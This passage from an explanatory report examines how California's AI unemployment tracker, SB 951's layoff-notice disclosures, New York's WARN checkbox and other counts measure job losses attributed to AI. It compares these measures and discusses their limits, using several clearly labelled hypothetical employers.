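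Before the layoffs, workers from the six employers filed around 100 claims a week in total, consistent with normal turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed higher for weeks. A disproportionate number came from people in high-exposure jobs. After allowing for normal turnover, Hyman and colleagues estimate that about 58 percent of the affected employees claimed benefits within ten weeks. Confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing figures for each employer.

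The 58 percent figure is useful because it shows that many well-qualified workers do file claims. The paper also cites the high-exposure group's 30.3 percent share of claims as evidence of this, but that figure is weaker support because it doesn't show how many exposed workers file claims after losing their jobs.

The exercise is limited as a test of the tracker because the report does not compare the six employers with similar companies that cut jobs for other reasons. Any large layoff produces a burst of claims, and at a technology company many of them will come from programmers and other exposed workers whatever the cause. The result shows that claims respond to mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but not whether they respond differently when AI is the cause.

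Unlike users of the public tracker, which has no breakdown by employer, the researchers also knew which employers to look at and when. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people in high-exposure jobs and 58 percent of them claim within the same three-month period. That adds 580 claims, which raises the three-month average by about 190, or less than half a percent of the statewide high-exposure figure. Companies would have to lay off about 3,600 such workers within three months to move the average by 700, a change the Lab treated as ordinary fluctuation in October. The Lab accepts this limit, writing that AI-related job losses have not been large enough to show up in the statewide totals.

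### The monthly figures since June

The newest release, on 12 November, covers October 2026. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports a three-month average of high-exposure claims of about 49,800 on the potential measure and 64,500 on the observed one. The observed figure is larger because that measure classifies more claims as high-exposure (38 percent in 2023–25, compared with 30.3 percent on the potential measure), not because AI use has overtaken AI's potential.

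| Data month | High-exposure claims, potential measure | High-exposure claims, observed measure | Seasonally adjusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 52,800 (up 500) | 72,500 (up 2,200) | Not stated |
| August | 52,200 (down 600) | 71,800 (down 700) | Unclear |
| September | 49,900 (down 2,300) | 65,300 (down 6,500) | No |
| October | 49,800 (down 700) | 64,500 (down 1,300) | Yes |

The rows can't be compared directly because the Lab seasonally adjusted October's figures but not September's. Seasonal adjustment removes the increases and decreases that happen at the same time every year. The October release reports that the potential figure fell by 700, from an adjusted 50,500 in September to 49,800. The rows show a difference of only 100 because September's unadjusted figure was 49,900.

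Seasonal adjustment can reverse the apparent trend in claims. The Lab's summary for September reports a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims, but the unadjusted figures below it fell by 4.4 and 9.1 percent. Someone who read only those figures would conclude that job losses among exposed workers were falling quickly. The August summary also refers to adjusted claims, but its figures were probably unadjusted too, because the September release uses them as the starting point for its unadjusted comparison.

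In all four months, the Lab judged the change to be within the range of recent fluctuations. The updates do not define that range or give a level at which the state would treat a rise as a warning. It is best to follow the trend by downloading the full data and using one measure, with seasonal variation handled the same way throughout. Some past months will probably change as EDD processes late and amended claims. The November figures are due on 17 December.

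### Who never appears in the data

The tracker covers only people who claim unemployment benefits, so it misses those who find new work quickly, leave the workforce, don't know about the benefits, or can't receive them because of their immigration status. It also misses the self-employed, including gig workers. This matters for AI in particular because a company can stop buying work from freelance translators or illustrators without laying anyone off. The California Policy Lab acknowledges that the tracker does not capture all AI-related job loss, but argues that claims are still among the most timely and widely used indicators of the labor market.

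Occupations are another source of error. Two people who did the same work may choose different job titles from the menu, and the researchers leave out the few claims with no title chosen. Random mistakes in choosing titles would tend to make the exposure groups look more alike and a real effect harder to see. EDD also withholds very small counts to protect privacy, so some detailed breakdowns have gaps.

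Young workers are probably the tracker's most important omission. Earlier research cited by Hyman and colleagues found that companies reduced entry-level staff in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the tracker shows no disproportionate rise in claims from younger people in those jobs. Hyman and colleagues don't find this surprising, since many young workers have not worked long enough or earned enough to qualify, and others may not know that they can claim. The tracker's charts omit people aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are small and erratic, though the downloadable data include them.

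The earlier studies also used a different measure, the number of people on company payrolls. That number falls when employers lay people off, don't replace those who leave, or hire fewer beginners. Unemployment claims reflect only the layoffs, so a decline in junior hiring could continue for years without changing the tracker's figures.

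## What must a layoff notice say about AI under Senate Bill 951?

From 1 January 2027, if AI or other automation was a substantial cause of job cuts, SB 951 will require an employer that owes a layoff notice under Cal-WARN to label the notice accordingly and describe the jobs, the work and the technology. Unemployment claims show which jobs people have lost, but not why.

Many descriptions of SB 951 are wrong because they cover earlier drafts. GovBuddy prints the final text, chapter 860 of the Statutes of 2026, below a summary of an early draft that required 90 days' notice. A Thomson Reuters (2026) analysis published on 4 August covers the 22 June version, which would have created a separate law for layoffs that technology caused "in whole". The Assembly then replaced the separate law with added disclosures in Cal-WARN, according to the official digest in the California State Senate's *Senate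 Supplemental File #2* (2026). A summary is out of date if it mentions a "California Worker Technological Displacement Act", a threshold of 25 workers, or a right of first bid on the employer's other jobs.

### Which job cuts the rule covers

The main new rule, section 1401(d) of the Labor Code, applies only if Cal-WARN already requires notice of the mass layoff, relocation or termination. The event must also be "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions".

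If a company with 300 people at one site replaces 45 of them with software, Cal-WARN requires no notice, so the company does not have to disclose anything. If it also lays off ten people there in the same 30 days because a contract ended, the total reaches 55, which is a mass layoff, and the company must give notice. Automation accounts for 45 of the 55 job losses, so the notice almost certainly needs to include the AI details.

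SB 951 does not define "substantial part" or set a percentage, so it is unclear whether a notice must mention automation when software replaces only 10 people in a layoff of 100. The company could argue that automation was a minor cause of the layoff as a whole and leave it out of the notice, even though it was the only cause of those 10 job losses.

The law defines AI as a machine-based system, with varying degrees of autonomy, that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. That includes chatbots, image-recognition software, and probably many older statistical programs. But an employer rarely needs to decide whether its software meets this definition, because the same disclosures apply to "other automated technology."

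SB 951 does not define "other automated technology." The phrase's ordinary meaning would include self-checkout machines, warehouse robots and payroll software that follows fixed rules, so a count of all the labeled notices would overstate the number that involve AI unless EDD separates them by type of technology.

The bill also does not define "replacing or automating employment positions." If AI tools let 40 accountants do the work of 100, the company can cut 60 positions without automating any accountant's whole job. Block described its layoffs roughly this way. "Replacing" seems broad enough to cover such cuts, but an employer could argue that the remaining accountants, not the software, replaced their colleagues. Cuts that only free up money for AI infrastructure, like Oracle's, probably fall outside the rule because AI has not taken over the lost positions.

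Section 1401(d) does not specify whether the technology behind a layoff must be the employer's own. A bank might install a chatbot and cancel its contract with an outside call center, which then lays off 80 people. The call center has automated nothing, but an AI system has arguably replaced its employees. SB 951's hiring provision refers to "the employer's use" of technology. Section 1401(d) has no such limit, which is a reason to think that the call center must disclose the cause, though it may know very little about the bank's chatbot.

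### The four additions to the notice

An employer covered by the rule must add:

1. the number of layoffs that are "substantially due" to automation, with the workers' occupation or job classification and their work location;
2. the job functions of those workers that AI or other technology will automate;
3. the "specific category or type" of technology involved;
4. the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.

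The first item overlaps with the federal list, which already includes job titles and the number of workers in each. Senate Bill 951 also requires the employer to count the automated jobs separately from any others it is cutting.

The second item may be the most useful to researchers. The tracker relies on estimates of which tasks AI could do, or on which tasks people bring to Claude, while the notices would show which tasks employers say they are automating. The phrase "will be automated" fits a planned change better than a completed one, but an employer that installed the software months before the layoff should still describe the functions, since the law has no exception for earlier automation.

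For the third item, "AI" alone is probably too vague, given the word "specific". "A customer-service chatbot based on a large language model" would be safer. The law does not require the notice to name the product or its supplier.

The text uses "technological displacement" in the third item and "technology displacement" in the fourth, and defines neither. The June draft defined "technological displacement", but that definition was removed along with the separate law. In context, both phrases must mean the automation-related job losses that section 1401(d) covers.

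Here is how an invented insurance company might meet all four requirements:

> **This notice is for a technology displacement**
>
> 1 March 2027
>
> Alder Valley Insurance will permanently lay off 64 employees at its office at 100 Example Avenue, Fresno, on 3 May 2027. The office will stay open. Automation is a substantial cause of 52 of these layoffs, which affect 40 claims clerks and 12 customer service representatives. The other 12 layoffs are in the sales department. Software will take over the following work from the 52 employees: reading claim forms, entering claim details, checking that documents are complete, and answering routine questions about the progress of a claim. The software is a document-processing system and a customer-service chatbot, both based on large language models.

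Alder Valley's notice would also have to include everything else that Cal-WARN already required. The full notice goes to the affected employees as well as to officials, so the claims clerks would learn which parts of their work the company intends to automate.

The company does not have to explain the 12 sales layoffs. SB 951 requires an employer to state a cause only when the cause is automation, and the employer never has to declare that automation played no part. A notice that does not mention automation could therefore come from a company that used none, one that considered automation's role too small to count, or one that overlooked the new rule.

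### What SB 951 leaves unchanged

SB 951 leaves Cal-WARN's size thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Workers who lose their jobs to AI therefore get no more notice than those laid off for other reasons. The civil penalty for failing to give notice remains up to $500 a day, and the bill creates no separate fine for leaving out the AI details.

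The law also does not restrict automation. An employer can replace workers with AI without permission, and it does not have to retrain them or offer them other jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, accurately describes it as giving workers "additional information on layoffs caused by AI".

### What EDD must publish

SB 951 requires EDD to put a summary of the technology-displacement notices on its website as part of its regular Cal-WARN reporting. EDD must also post a statewide summary of the reported displacements every quarter.

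EDD has considerable freedom over what these summaries contain. It could add the job functions and types of technology to its twice-weekly WARN Report, or publish little more than employers' names and the number of jobs affected. The law does not require it to post the notices in full or break down the quarterly figures by occupation. If EDD chose the shorter format, the public would miss much of what makes the new notices useful.

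The law sets no deadline for the first quarterly summary. The first full quarter under the new rule ends on 31 March 2027, so a summary could appear that spring. It would count announced job losses, including some that had not yet happened.

EDD estimated that the April draft would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The department also warned that the necessary changes to its computer systems could make a start on 1 January 2027 "operationally infeasible". The final law should be cheaper to administer, because the April draft also required EDD to handle notices about hiring, but it provides no money for the work. Computer problems at EDD could delay the summaries, but they would not excuse employers from adding the required details to their notices.

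SB 951 does not require EDD to produce a form or guidance for employers. EDD issued its information notice on SB 617, the previous change to Cal-WARN, on 6 January 2026, five days after that law took effect. If EDD follows the same timetable, employers that send notices in the first days of 2027 will have to work from the statute.

### The 2028 report on hiring

SB 951 addresses companies that stop hiring because of AI but lay nobody off only by requiring a study from EDD. New Labor Code section 1402.7 requires EDD to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects businesses' hiring practices, including its impact on industries and occupations statewide and in each region.

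The report must contain at least one of the following:

- recommendations for a public notice when an employer makes a technological cessation in hiring, including when the notice would be due, what it would contain, how EDD would use it, and how to make sure that it is accurate;
- a summary of trends in hiring demand, grouped by how exposed industries or occupations are to AI;
- a summary of how businesses use AI and how this affects their hiring;
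- a summary of existing research on AI and hiring.

EDD needs to include only one of these, so it could meet the requirement without recommending anything about hiring notices. The second option would probably add the most to the tracker, which uses a similar grouping but counts only people who claim benefits.

A technological cessation in hiring means that an employer permanently stops hiring or contracting for an occupation or position, at least partly because of its own use of AI or other automation. Suppose a design studio permanently stops hiring junior illustrators and buying work from freelancers, partly because it now uses AI, but keeps its three staff illustrators. That would qualify even though no staff member loses a job, and even if the studio hired more people elsewhere and its total number of positions did not fall.

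The definition is broader than the layoff rule in two ways. Automation need only be part of the cause, not a substantial part, and contractors count. But the end of hiring must be permanent, which may be hard to prove. A company that has advertised no junior jobs for a year may not have decided whether to advertise them again.

For now, the definition matters only for EDD's report. The design studio has no duty to tell its staff, EDD or anyone else what it has done. Section 1402.7 gives EDD no new power to make businesses answer questions, so the department may have to rely on those that volunteer information. Some of it could come from the business feedback that EDD must summarize under Newsom's order.

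Section 1402.7 expires on 1 January 2029, a year after the report is due. The disclosure rule for layoff notices has no expiry date.

### When the law takes effect

SB 951 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill sets no effective date, so the general rule in Public.law's *Government Code section 9600* applies. Under that rule, a law from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period that starts when it is enacted. Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, so the period ends on 29 December. The California Legislature's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026) also gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for bills enacted by 2 October 2026.

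A Newsweek article of 3 December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), gives a different effective date for SB 951, July 2027. That appears to be the date for SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), an article by the human resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, gives 1 July 2027 as that law's start date. The two bills are easy to confuse because Newsom signed them on the same day and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored or co-sponsored both. An employer that waited until July 2027 to comply with SB 951 would be six months late.

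Because employers must give 60 days' notice, the first labeled notices will mostly concern layoffs in March 2027 or later. For a layoff on 15 February 2027, the employer must send its notice by 17 December 2026, before the new rule applies. A notice sent on 1 January can cover layoffs from 2 March onward. SB 951 has no special rule for layoffs that straddle the start date, but it governs what employers put in a notice, so the date of the notice is the natural test of whether the new rule applies.

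### How the law relates to the governor's order

Reyes introduced SB 951 before Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26, so the bill did not result from the order. It became law before the Labor Agency's recommendations on Cal-WARN were due.

The bill's final wording came after the order. According to LegiScan, the Assembly last amended the bill on 21 August and passed it 56 to 15 on 31 August. The Senate accepted the changes the same day. Amending Cal-WARN instead of creating a separate law brought the bill closer to the subject of the Labor Agency's review, but the timing alone does not show that the order influenced the bill.

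Newsom's office announced the signing in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) and presented the new worker protections as "building on" the order. That reasonably describes his policies, but SB 951 does not mention the order or carry out any of its instructions. The Labor Agency still had to recommend changes to Cal-WARN, even though the Legislature had just changed it.

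## Can anyone tell which layoffs AI caused?

SB 951 leaves employers to judge whether AI or other automation was a substantial cause of their layoffs. New York has asked employers a similar question since March 2025, and in the first year none blamed technology. Yet companies across the United States publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026. These figures differ so much partly because people mean different things by "caused".

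### Three layoffs with AI behind them

Imagine that three California companies each lay off 60 people at one large office:

- **A travel company** has installed a chatbot that handles calls its booking agents used to take.
- **A software company** lets recruiters and event planners go because it needs the money for AI servers. Nobody takes over their work.
- **A bank** lays off junior analysts because its executives expect AI agents to do that work within a year. It has not bought any yet.

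Each company could truthfully tell a reporter that AI was the reason for its layoffs, but SB 951's AI disclosures apply only when technology causes a layoff by "replacing or automating employment positions".

The travel company clearly has to make the disclosures, but it may struggle to work out how many jobs the chatbot eliminated. Suppose it had 100 agents, the chatbot takes half the calls, and a weak season cuts the number of calls by a fifth. The company now needs 40 agents. If it calculates the chatbot's effect first, the chatbot eliminated 50 jobs and the weak season 10. If it starts with the weak season, the season eliminated 20 jobs and the chatbot 40. SB 951 requires the company to report the number of layoffs "substantially due" to automation, but it has no rule for dividing jobs between two causes.

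The software company probably has nothing to disclose, since no technology has taken over a recruiter's position. The rest of section 1401(d), in GovBuddy's copy, supports this reading. It requires a covered employer to list the job functions that technology will automate, and this company would have none to list. The answer could change if the company also gave its remaining recruiters an AI tool for screening applicants. It would then have two reasons for the cuts and would have to judge whether automation was a "substantial" one.

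The bank is the hardest case because the statute's wording supports either reading. The notice must list functions that "will be automated", which fits work that software has not yet taken over. But it must also give the type of technology that "substantially resulted in" the displacement, and a system the bank doesn't own has not displaced anyone. A court might distinguish a bank with a signed contract and an installation date from one whose executives have only a general belief about where AI is heading. If the agents then can't do the work, the bank may hire analysts again, and the automation described in its notice will not have happened.

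Real companies give all these kinds of reasons. Amazon's chief executive wrote that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years", according to the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. Layoffs made now because of that expectation would resemble the bank's. Oracle's cuts seem to fit two of these kinds. The Assembly privacy committee described them as a way to pay for AI infrastructure, but Oracle attributes workforce reductions to the use of AI "across our operations" in its latest annual report, quoted in Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Both explanations may be true, but for different jobs.

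To be sure that AI caused a layoff, someone would have to know whether the employer would have cut the job without AI. The travel company can estimate this from its call records. A company that reorganizes five departments during a slow year, while its staff are starting to use AI, may not know.

### New York's first year

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to collect more information from employers that file layoff notices. The department responded in March by adding a checkbox about "technological innovation or automation" to its online form, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State* reports that employers that check the box must then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else.

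Published descriptions all use the phrase "technological innovation or automation", but the words around it differ. In National Law Review's version, employers report whether technology "contributed" to the layoffs. In TheWrap's, they check the box if the cuts are "due to" it. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) uses "related to". If automation was one of five reasons for the layoffs, an employer should check the box under "contributed" but might reasonably leave it empty under "due to".

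The choice of verb has made no visible difference so far. Nearly a year after the change, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers, and no employer had given AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. In May 2026, National Law Review still found no notice in which an employer attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Employers cited reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

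Giella repeated the finding in December 2026, but she wrote of "the year since New York made the change", which was by then 21 months old, so her article doesn't establish that the box stayed empty through the summer and fall. The state's public list does give a reason for each notice, though some reasons are uninformative. On 30 November the state posted two notices from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, covering 888 workers, with the reason "Other", according to Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026). The listing doesn't show whether technology was involved.

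All 162 employers left the automation box empty. If one employer in 50 were willing to check it, and each decided independently, the chance of that happening would be about 4 percent. The share of employers willing to report automation is therefore probably below one in 50. The empty boxes don't show how many employers had automation-related layoffs to report.

AI may have been causing few layoffs in New York at the time. In August 2025 the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. More of them were using AI than a year earlier, but very few reported laying anyone off because of it. They were more likely to retrain staff, and some had scaled back hiring. Businesses have less reason to hide AI layoffs in a survey than in a public filing, so the low number was probably real, at least in 2025, though the businesses expected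 more layoffs later.

New York's thresholds may also exclude some layoffs from the count. Gutstein and Uddin write that a mass layoff requires notice if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce, or at least 250 regardless of their share. (TheWrap's description of a mass layoff as 50 or more workers doesn't match these thresholds.) A company that cuts 200 people from a headquarters of 5,000 meets neither threshold, so New York may never receive a notice if AI lets a large office make small cuts in every department.

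Some employers may also have left the box empty when they should have checked it. The Legislature never added the question to New York's layoff-notice statute, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer, as National Law Review points out. They may also doubt that their software counts as "technological innovation or automation", or that the box applies when AI was only one cause. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox "mandatory". It may well be mandatory as part of the department's form, but because the question isn't in the statute, employers have little idea what would happen if they ignored it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance.

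### The Challenger count

The figure of 142,393 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Every month it publishes the total job cuts announced by US employers, sorted by industry and by the reason companies cite. The report counts corporate layoff announcements and uses mass-layoff data from state labor departments (CME Group, 2026). The Assembly privacy committee therefore went too far when it wrote that AI "was responsible for" 54,836 layoffs in 2025, because the count shows only that employers cited AI for that many.

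AI's share of announced job cuts has grown quickly, partly because total cuts have fallen. In January–November 2025, companies cited AI for 54,694 of 1,170,821 job cuts, or less than 5 percent, according to BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025). Giella gives AI's share for the same months of 2026 as 21 percent. The number of cuts attributed to AI grew to 2.6 times its 2025 level, while announced cuts of all kinds fell to roughly 680,000. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 percent.

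The monthly figures are also very uneven. Subtracting the January–November number for 2025 from the full-year number leaves only 142 AI-attributed cuts for December. CME Group puts the May 2026 figure at 38,579, which was 40 percent of that month's cuts and more than a quarter of the AI total for the eleven months. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI had returned "in a big way" in November after three quiet months, and that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it as well as technology companies. Swings this large probably reflect a few large announcements. They are a poor guide to how fast software is taking over work, which presumably happens more gradually.

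CME Group warns readers to treat the report with caution, partly because it does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. If a company announces 10,000 job cuts over three years, the report could count all of them in a single month, even though some may never happen.

### Why the two counts disagree

The gap between New York's and Challenger's figures is smaller than it looks. If AI had accounted for the same share of New York's 28,300 layoffs as it did of announced cuts nationally in 2025, about 1,300 workers would have been on notices that cited it. Employers in the New York count laid off an average of 175 people each, so seven or eight employers leaving the AI box empty could explain the whole difference. Challenger's much larger AI figures date from 2026, and New York's published counts cover only the first months of that year.

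Challenger's AI category can also cover a wider range of layoffs. Paoli (2025), reporting on the firm's figures for October 2025, described companies that were cutting costs to "make room for AI integration". Those companies are more like the software company that needs money for servers than the travel company with its chatbot. If the software company and the bank cited AI when they announced their layoffs, Challenger could count both. It isn't clear that either would have to check New York's box, since no technology had yet taken over anyone's work.

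A third difference is who gives the reason, and to whom. Chief executives explain layoffs to investors, while a manager or lawyer usually fills in the state's form, so one company can easily give two different answers. In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024). The article described companies as trying to show investors AI's savings without alarming everyone else.

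### Reasons to exaggerate, reasons to keep quiet

A company sounds more modern and efficient if it blames its layoffs on AI than if it blames falling sales or careless hiring, which suggest bad management. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate AI's role, which critics call "AI-washing".

The most direct evidence is a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the website Resume.org, which the Assembly privacy committee cites in its analysis of SB 951. It found that 55 percent of companies expected layoffs in 2026 and that 44 percent of those named AI as a top driver. But 59 percent admitted that they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Some may have been emphasizing a real cause, and a hiring manager may not know why the board approved a layoff. Still, these admissions are a good reason to doubt any count that relies on companies'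 announcements.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the popular belief that AI is replacing software engineers seems to come from AI-washing. He cites New York's disclosures as part of his evidence. They support his argument only if employers that replaced workers with AI would have checked the box, and there are good reasons to think many would not have.

Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned, the week Hochul announced the plan, that employers might be reluctant to admit AI's role. Sarah Rodehorst, who heads a company that makes layoff software, saw "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Both are informed predictions and don't prove that any particular employer concealed anything.

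Pressure from unions and lawsuits is easier to infer than to document. A union that learns from a notice that software will take over its members' work can raise automation in the next contract talks. A lawyer for the workers can compare the notice with what the employer does afterward. If the travel company cites a chatbot as the reason for laying off 60 agents, most of them over 50, and then hires 20 younger agents, the workers can use the notice as evidence in an age discrimination case. An employer that cites "economic conditions" risks less, because almost any later hiring is consistent with that reason.

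Oracle has acknowledged AI's role in job cuts in its annual report, a document in which companies face legal liability for misleading investors. It states that the use of AI has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Oracle let about 21,000 employees go in a year, according to Tech.co, but it does not say in that sentence how many of them AI replaced.

Challenger's 21 percent is probably too high as a measure of jobs AI has taken over, because companies benefit from mentioning AI and the category can include cuts made only to fund AI spending. New York's zero is probably too low, though perhaps not by much for 2025. Neither source allows a good estimate of the true number.

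### How four rules put the question

Connecticut became the second state to ask employers about AI's role in layoffs. Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green Authors Article in Databird Business Journal* dates the signing of the state's Public Act 26-15 to May 2026, while Giella gives June. The layoff provision took effect on 1 October. An employer that files a federal WARN notice with the state's labor department must also state whether the job cuts are "related to" its use of AI or another technological change, according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Ogletree Deakins notes that the federal act applies to employers with 100 or more employees, so smaller ones need not answer.

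In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have employers report AI's effects on jobs separately from layoff notices. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would have 180 days after enactment to decide which private companies must do the same. House members from both parties introduced a version in June 2026, according to Giella.

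| | New York's form | Connecticut's law | SB 951 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since March 2025 | In force since 1 October 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed |
| Who answers | Employers that file a state layoff notice | Employers that file a federal WARN notice in Connecticut | Employers that owe a Cal-WARN notice | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies |
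| Link between technology and layoffs | Technology "contributed", or the layoffs are "related" or "due" to it (accounts differ) | Layoffs "related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change | Automation caused them wholly or in substantial part, by replacing or automating positions | Layoffs "substantially due" to AI taking over the workers' functions |
| Detail | The technology | Yes or no | Number of jobs, occupations, location, functions and type of technology | Numbers laid off, hired, retrained and not replaced, with industry codes |
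| Is an answer compulsory? | Unclear | Yes | Only if automation was a substantial cause | Yes, but the bill contains no penalty |

Connecticut's "related to" test is the broadest of those with settled wording. The travel company would have to answer yes there even if the chatbot had played only a minor part. The software company might have to as well, depending on whether buying servers counts as "use" of AI. But the test is so broad that a yes may mean either that AI replaced 60 people or that it helped a manager draw up the new organization chart, and Connecticut does not require employers to explain which.

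The federal bill's narrower test avoids one of SB 951's problems by referring to the "functions" that workers performed instead of their "positions". That wording plainly covers a company that needs fewer accountants because AI does part of each one's work. The bill also has no minimum layoff size, so a public company that replaced three people would report three. It covers only AI, though, so a warehouse that replaced packers with simple conveyor machinery would have to disclose this in California but not to the federal government.

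The federal bill would give workers no warning, because companies would report after a quarter ends. It would give a fuller picture, though, because companies would also report people they hired because of AI, people they were retraining, and positions they had decided not to fill. The Department of Labor would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end and analyze the net effect every second quarter.

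New York legislators have tried to replace the checkbox with stronger requirements. One State Senate bill would put the checkbox question into the layoff-notice statute, which would settle whether employers have to answer it. Another bill, the AI Labor Information Act, passed the Legislature in 2026 and was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI displaced, how many hours it cut, how many jobs it created and how many positions they chose not to refill.

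A third proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", uses the same causation test as SB 951, "in whole or in substantial part", but applies it to the "introduction or expanded use" of automated technology. That wording would make the bank's case easier to decide, because the bank has introduced nothing yet and so probably falls outside it. National Law Review reports that the bill would also require employers to identify the AI system's supplier, and that willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.

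### Will California get better answers?

California's notices should be more informative than New York's when employers do admit to automation. A New York employer that checks the box only has to identify the technology. The travel company would have to tell California how many booking agents the chatbot replaced, where they worked and which of their tasks it took over. Researchers could use those details even without accepting the company's view of the cause.

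The detail also makes a misleading notice easier to challenge. The notice goes to the 60 booking agents, who know whether a chatbot has been taking their calls and can object if the company leaves out the AI label. Workers are less able to judge a claim like the bank's, which is about software it plans to buy.

SB 951 also has a firmer legal basis than New York's checkbox, and the Legislature improved the bill's causation test. The June draft covered only layoffs that technology caused "in whole". The travel company could have avoided that version by citing its weak season, and nearly every employer could cite something similar. The Assembly privacy committee proposed adding "or in substantial part", which stopped companies from avoiding the bill this way when automation was plainly a major cause.

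The weakness is that employers can still avoid mentioning automation by deciding that its part was not substantial, whereas a Connecticut employer has to answer yes or no. Employers that were unwilling to check a box in New York have even more reason to avoid saying yes in California. In New York, saying yes leads to a second screen on a government website, but in California the employer has to put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of a letter to every affected worker.

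Some employers will use the AI label anyway. A chief executive who has told investors that AI made a layoff possible will find it awkward to send California a notice that doesn't mention AI, and several companies that have made such statements have large offices in the state. California will therefore probably receive more labeled notices in 2027 than New York's zero. But most will likely come from companies that have already talked about AI in public, so EDD's quarterly totals should be read as a minimum.

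A better rule would combine the two states' approaches by requiring every layoff notice to include a yes-or-no question about automation, followed by California's detailed questions if the answer is yes. But the notices would still cover only companies that cut jobs. To learn whether AI was the cause, researchers also need to know about similar companies that adopted the same technology and kept their staff or hired more. Of the four rules, only the federal bill would collect any information like this. It would require companies to report the people they hired and retrained because of AI, even if they had laid no one off.

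## How early do layoff notices and other signals warn, and do they help workers?

A layoff notice should reach workers and officials about two months before the jobs end, whatever reason it gives, if any. The tracker's figures come out about six weeks after they end. A company may stop hiring because of AI long before it lays anyone off, but California keeps no record of that. Of these signals, only the notice goes directly to the people about to lose their jobs. Research from Sweden suggests that notice helps them, mainly because they can look for work while they still have a job.

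### One layoff, from the hiring stop to the published data

Suppose a payroll company in Sacramento starts using AI to answer customers' questions. It stops hiring for its support team in the spring of 2026, decides in July to lay off 60 of the team's 100 members, and sends the notice on 1 August.

| Date | Event | Days after the notice | Who can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | The company stops hiring for the team | Months before | Managers |
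| July 2026 | Executives decide on the layoff | Weeks before | Executives and their advisers |
| 1 August | The company sends the notice | 0 | The 60 workers, EDD and local officials |
| 4 August or later | EDD lists the notice in its WARN Report | 3 or more | Anyone |
| 30 September | The jobs end | 60 | The workers and the company |
| October | The workers' unemployment claims are counted | 61 or more | EDD |
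| 12 November | The tracker shows October's claims | 103 | Anyone |
| About July 2027 | Federal estimates of California's 2026 layoffs appear | About 350 | Anyone |

California Policy Lab dates each claim by the end of its week, so a claim filed on 30 September counts toward October because that week ends on 3 October. The tracker's October figures came out 43 days after the layoff. By then, a worker who applied at once would be about six weeks into a maximum of 26 weeks of benefits.

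The three-month averages on the tracker's charts add more delay. If claims rose in October and stayed at the higher level, the average would show a third of the increase on 12 November, two thirds on 17 December and all of it on 14 January, 166 days after the notice.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) describes the tracker as "an early warning system" that would help the state anticipate job loss. The tracker detects job losses that have already happened, so "monitoring system" would be a more accurate name. It gives the 60 support workers no warning. It could warn people in similar jobs elsewhere if a first wave of layoffs were large enough to show in the figures and other companies followed months later. It could also help officials decide where to offer training.

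The tracker's main advantage over the state's ordinary statistics is that it sorts claims by occupation and AI exposure. It isn't much faster. It showed August's claims on 17 September, and California EDD (2026) scheduled its regular August jobs report for the next day.

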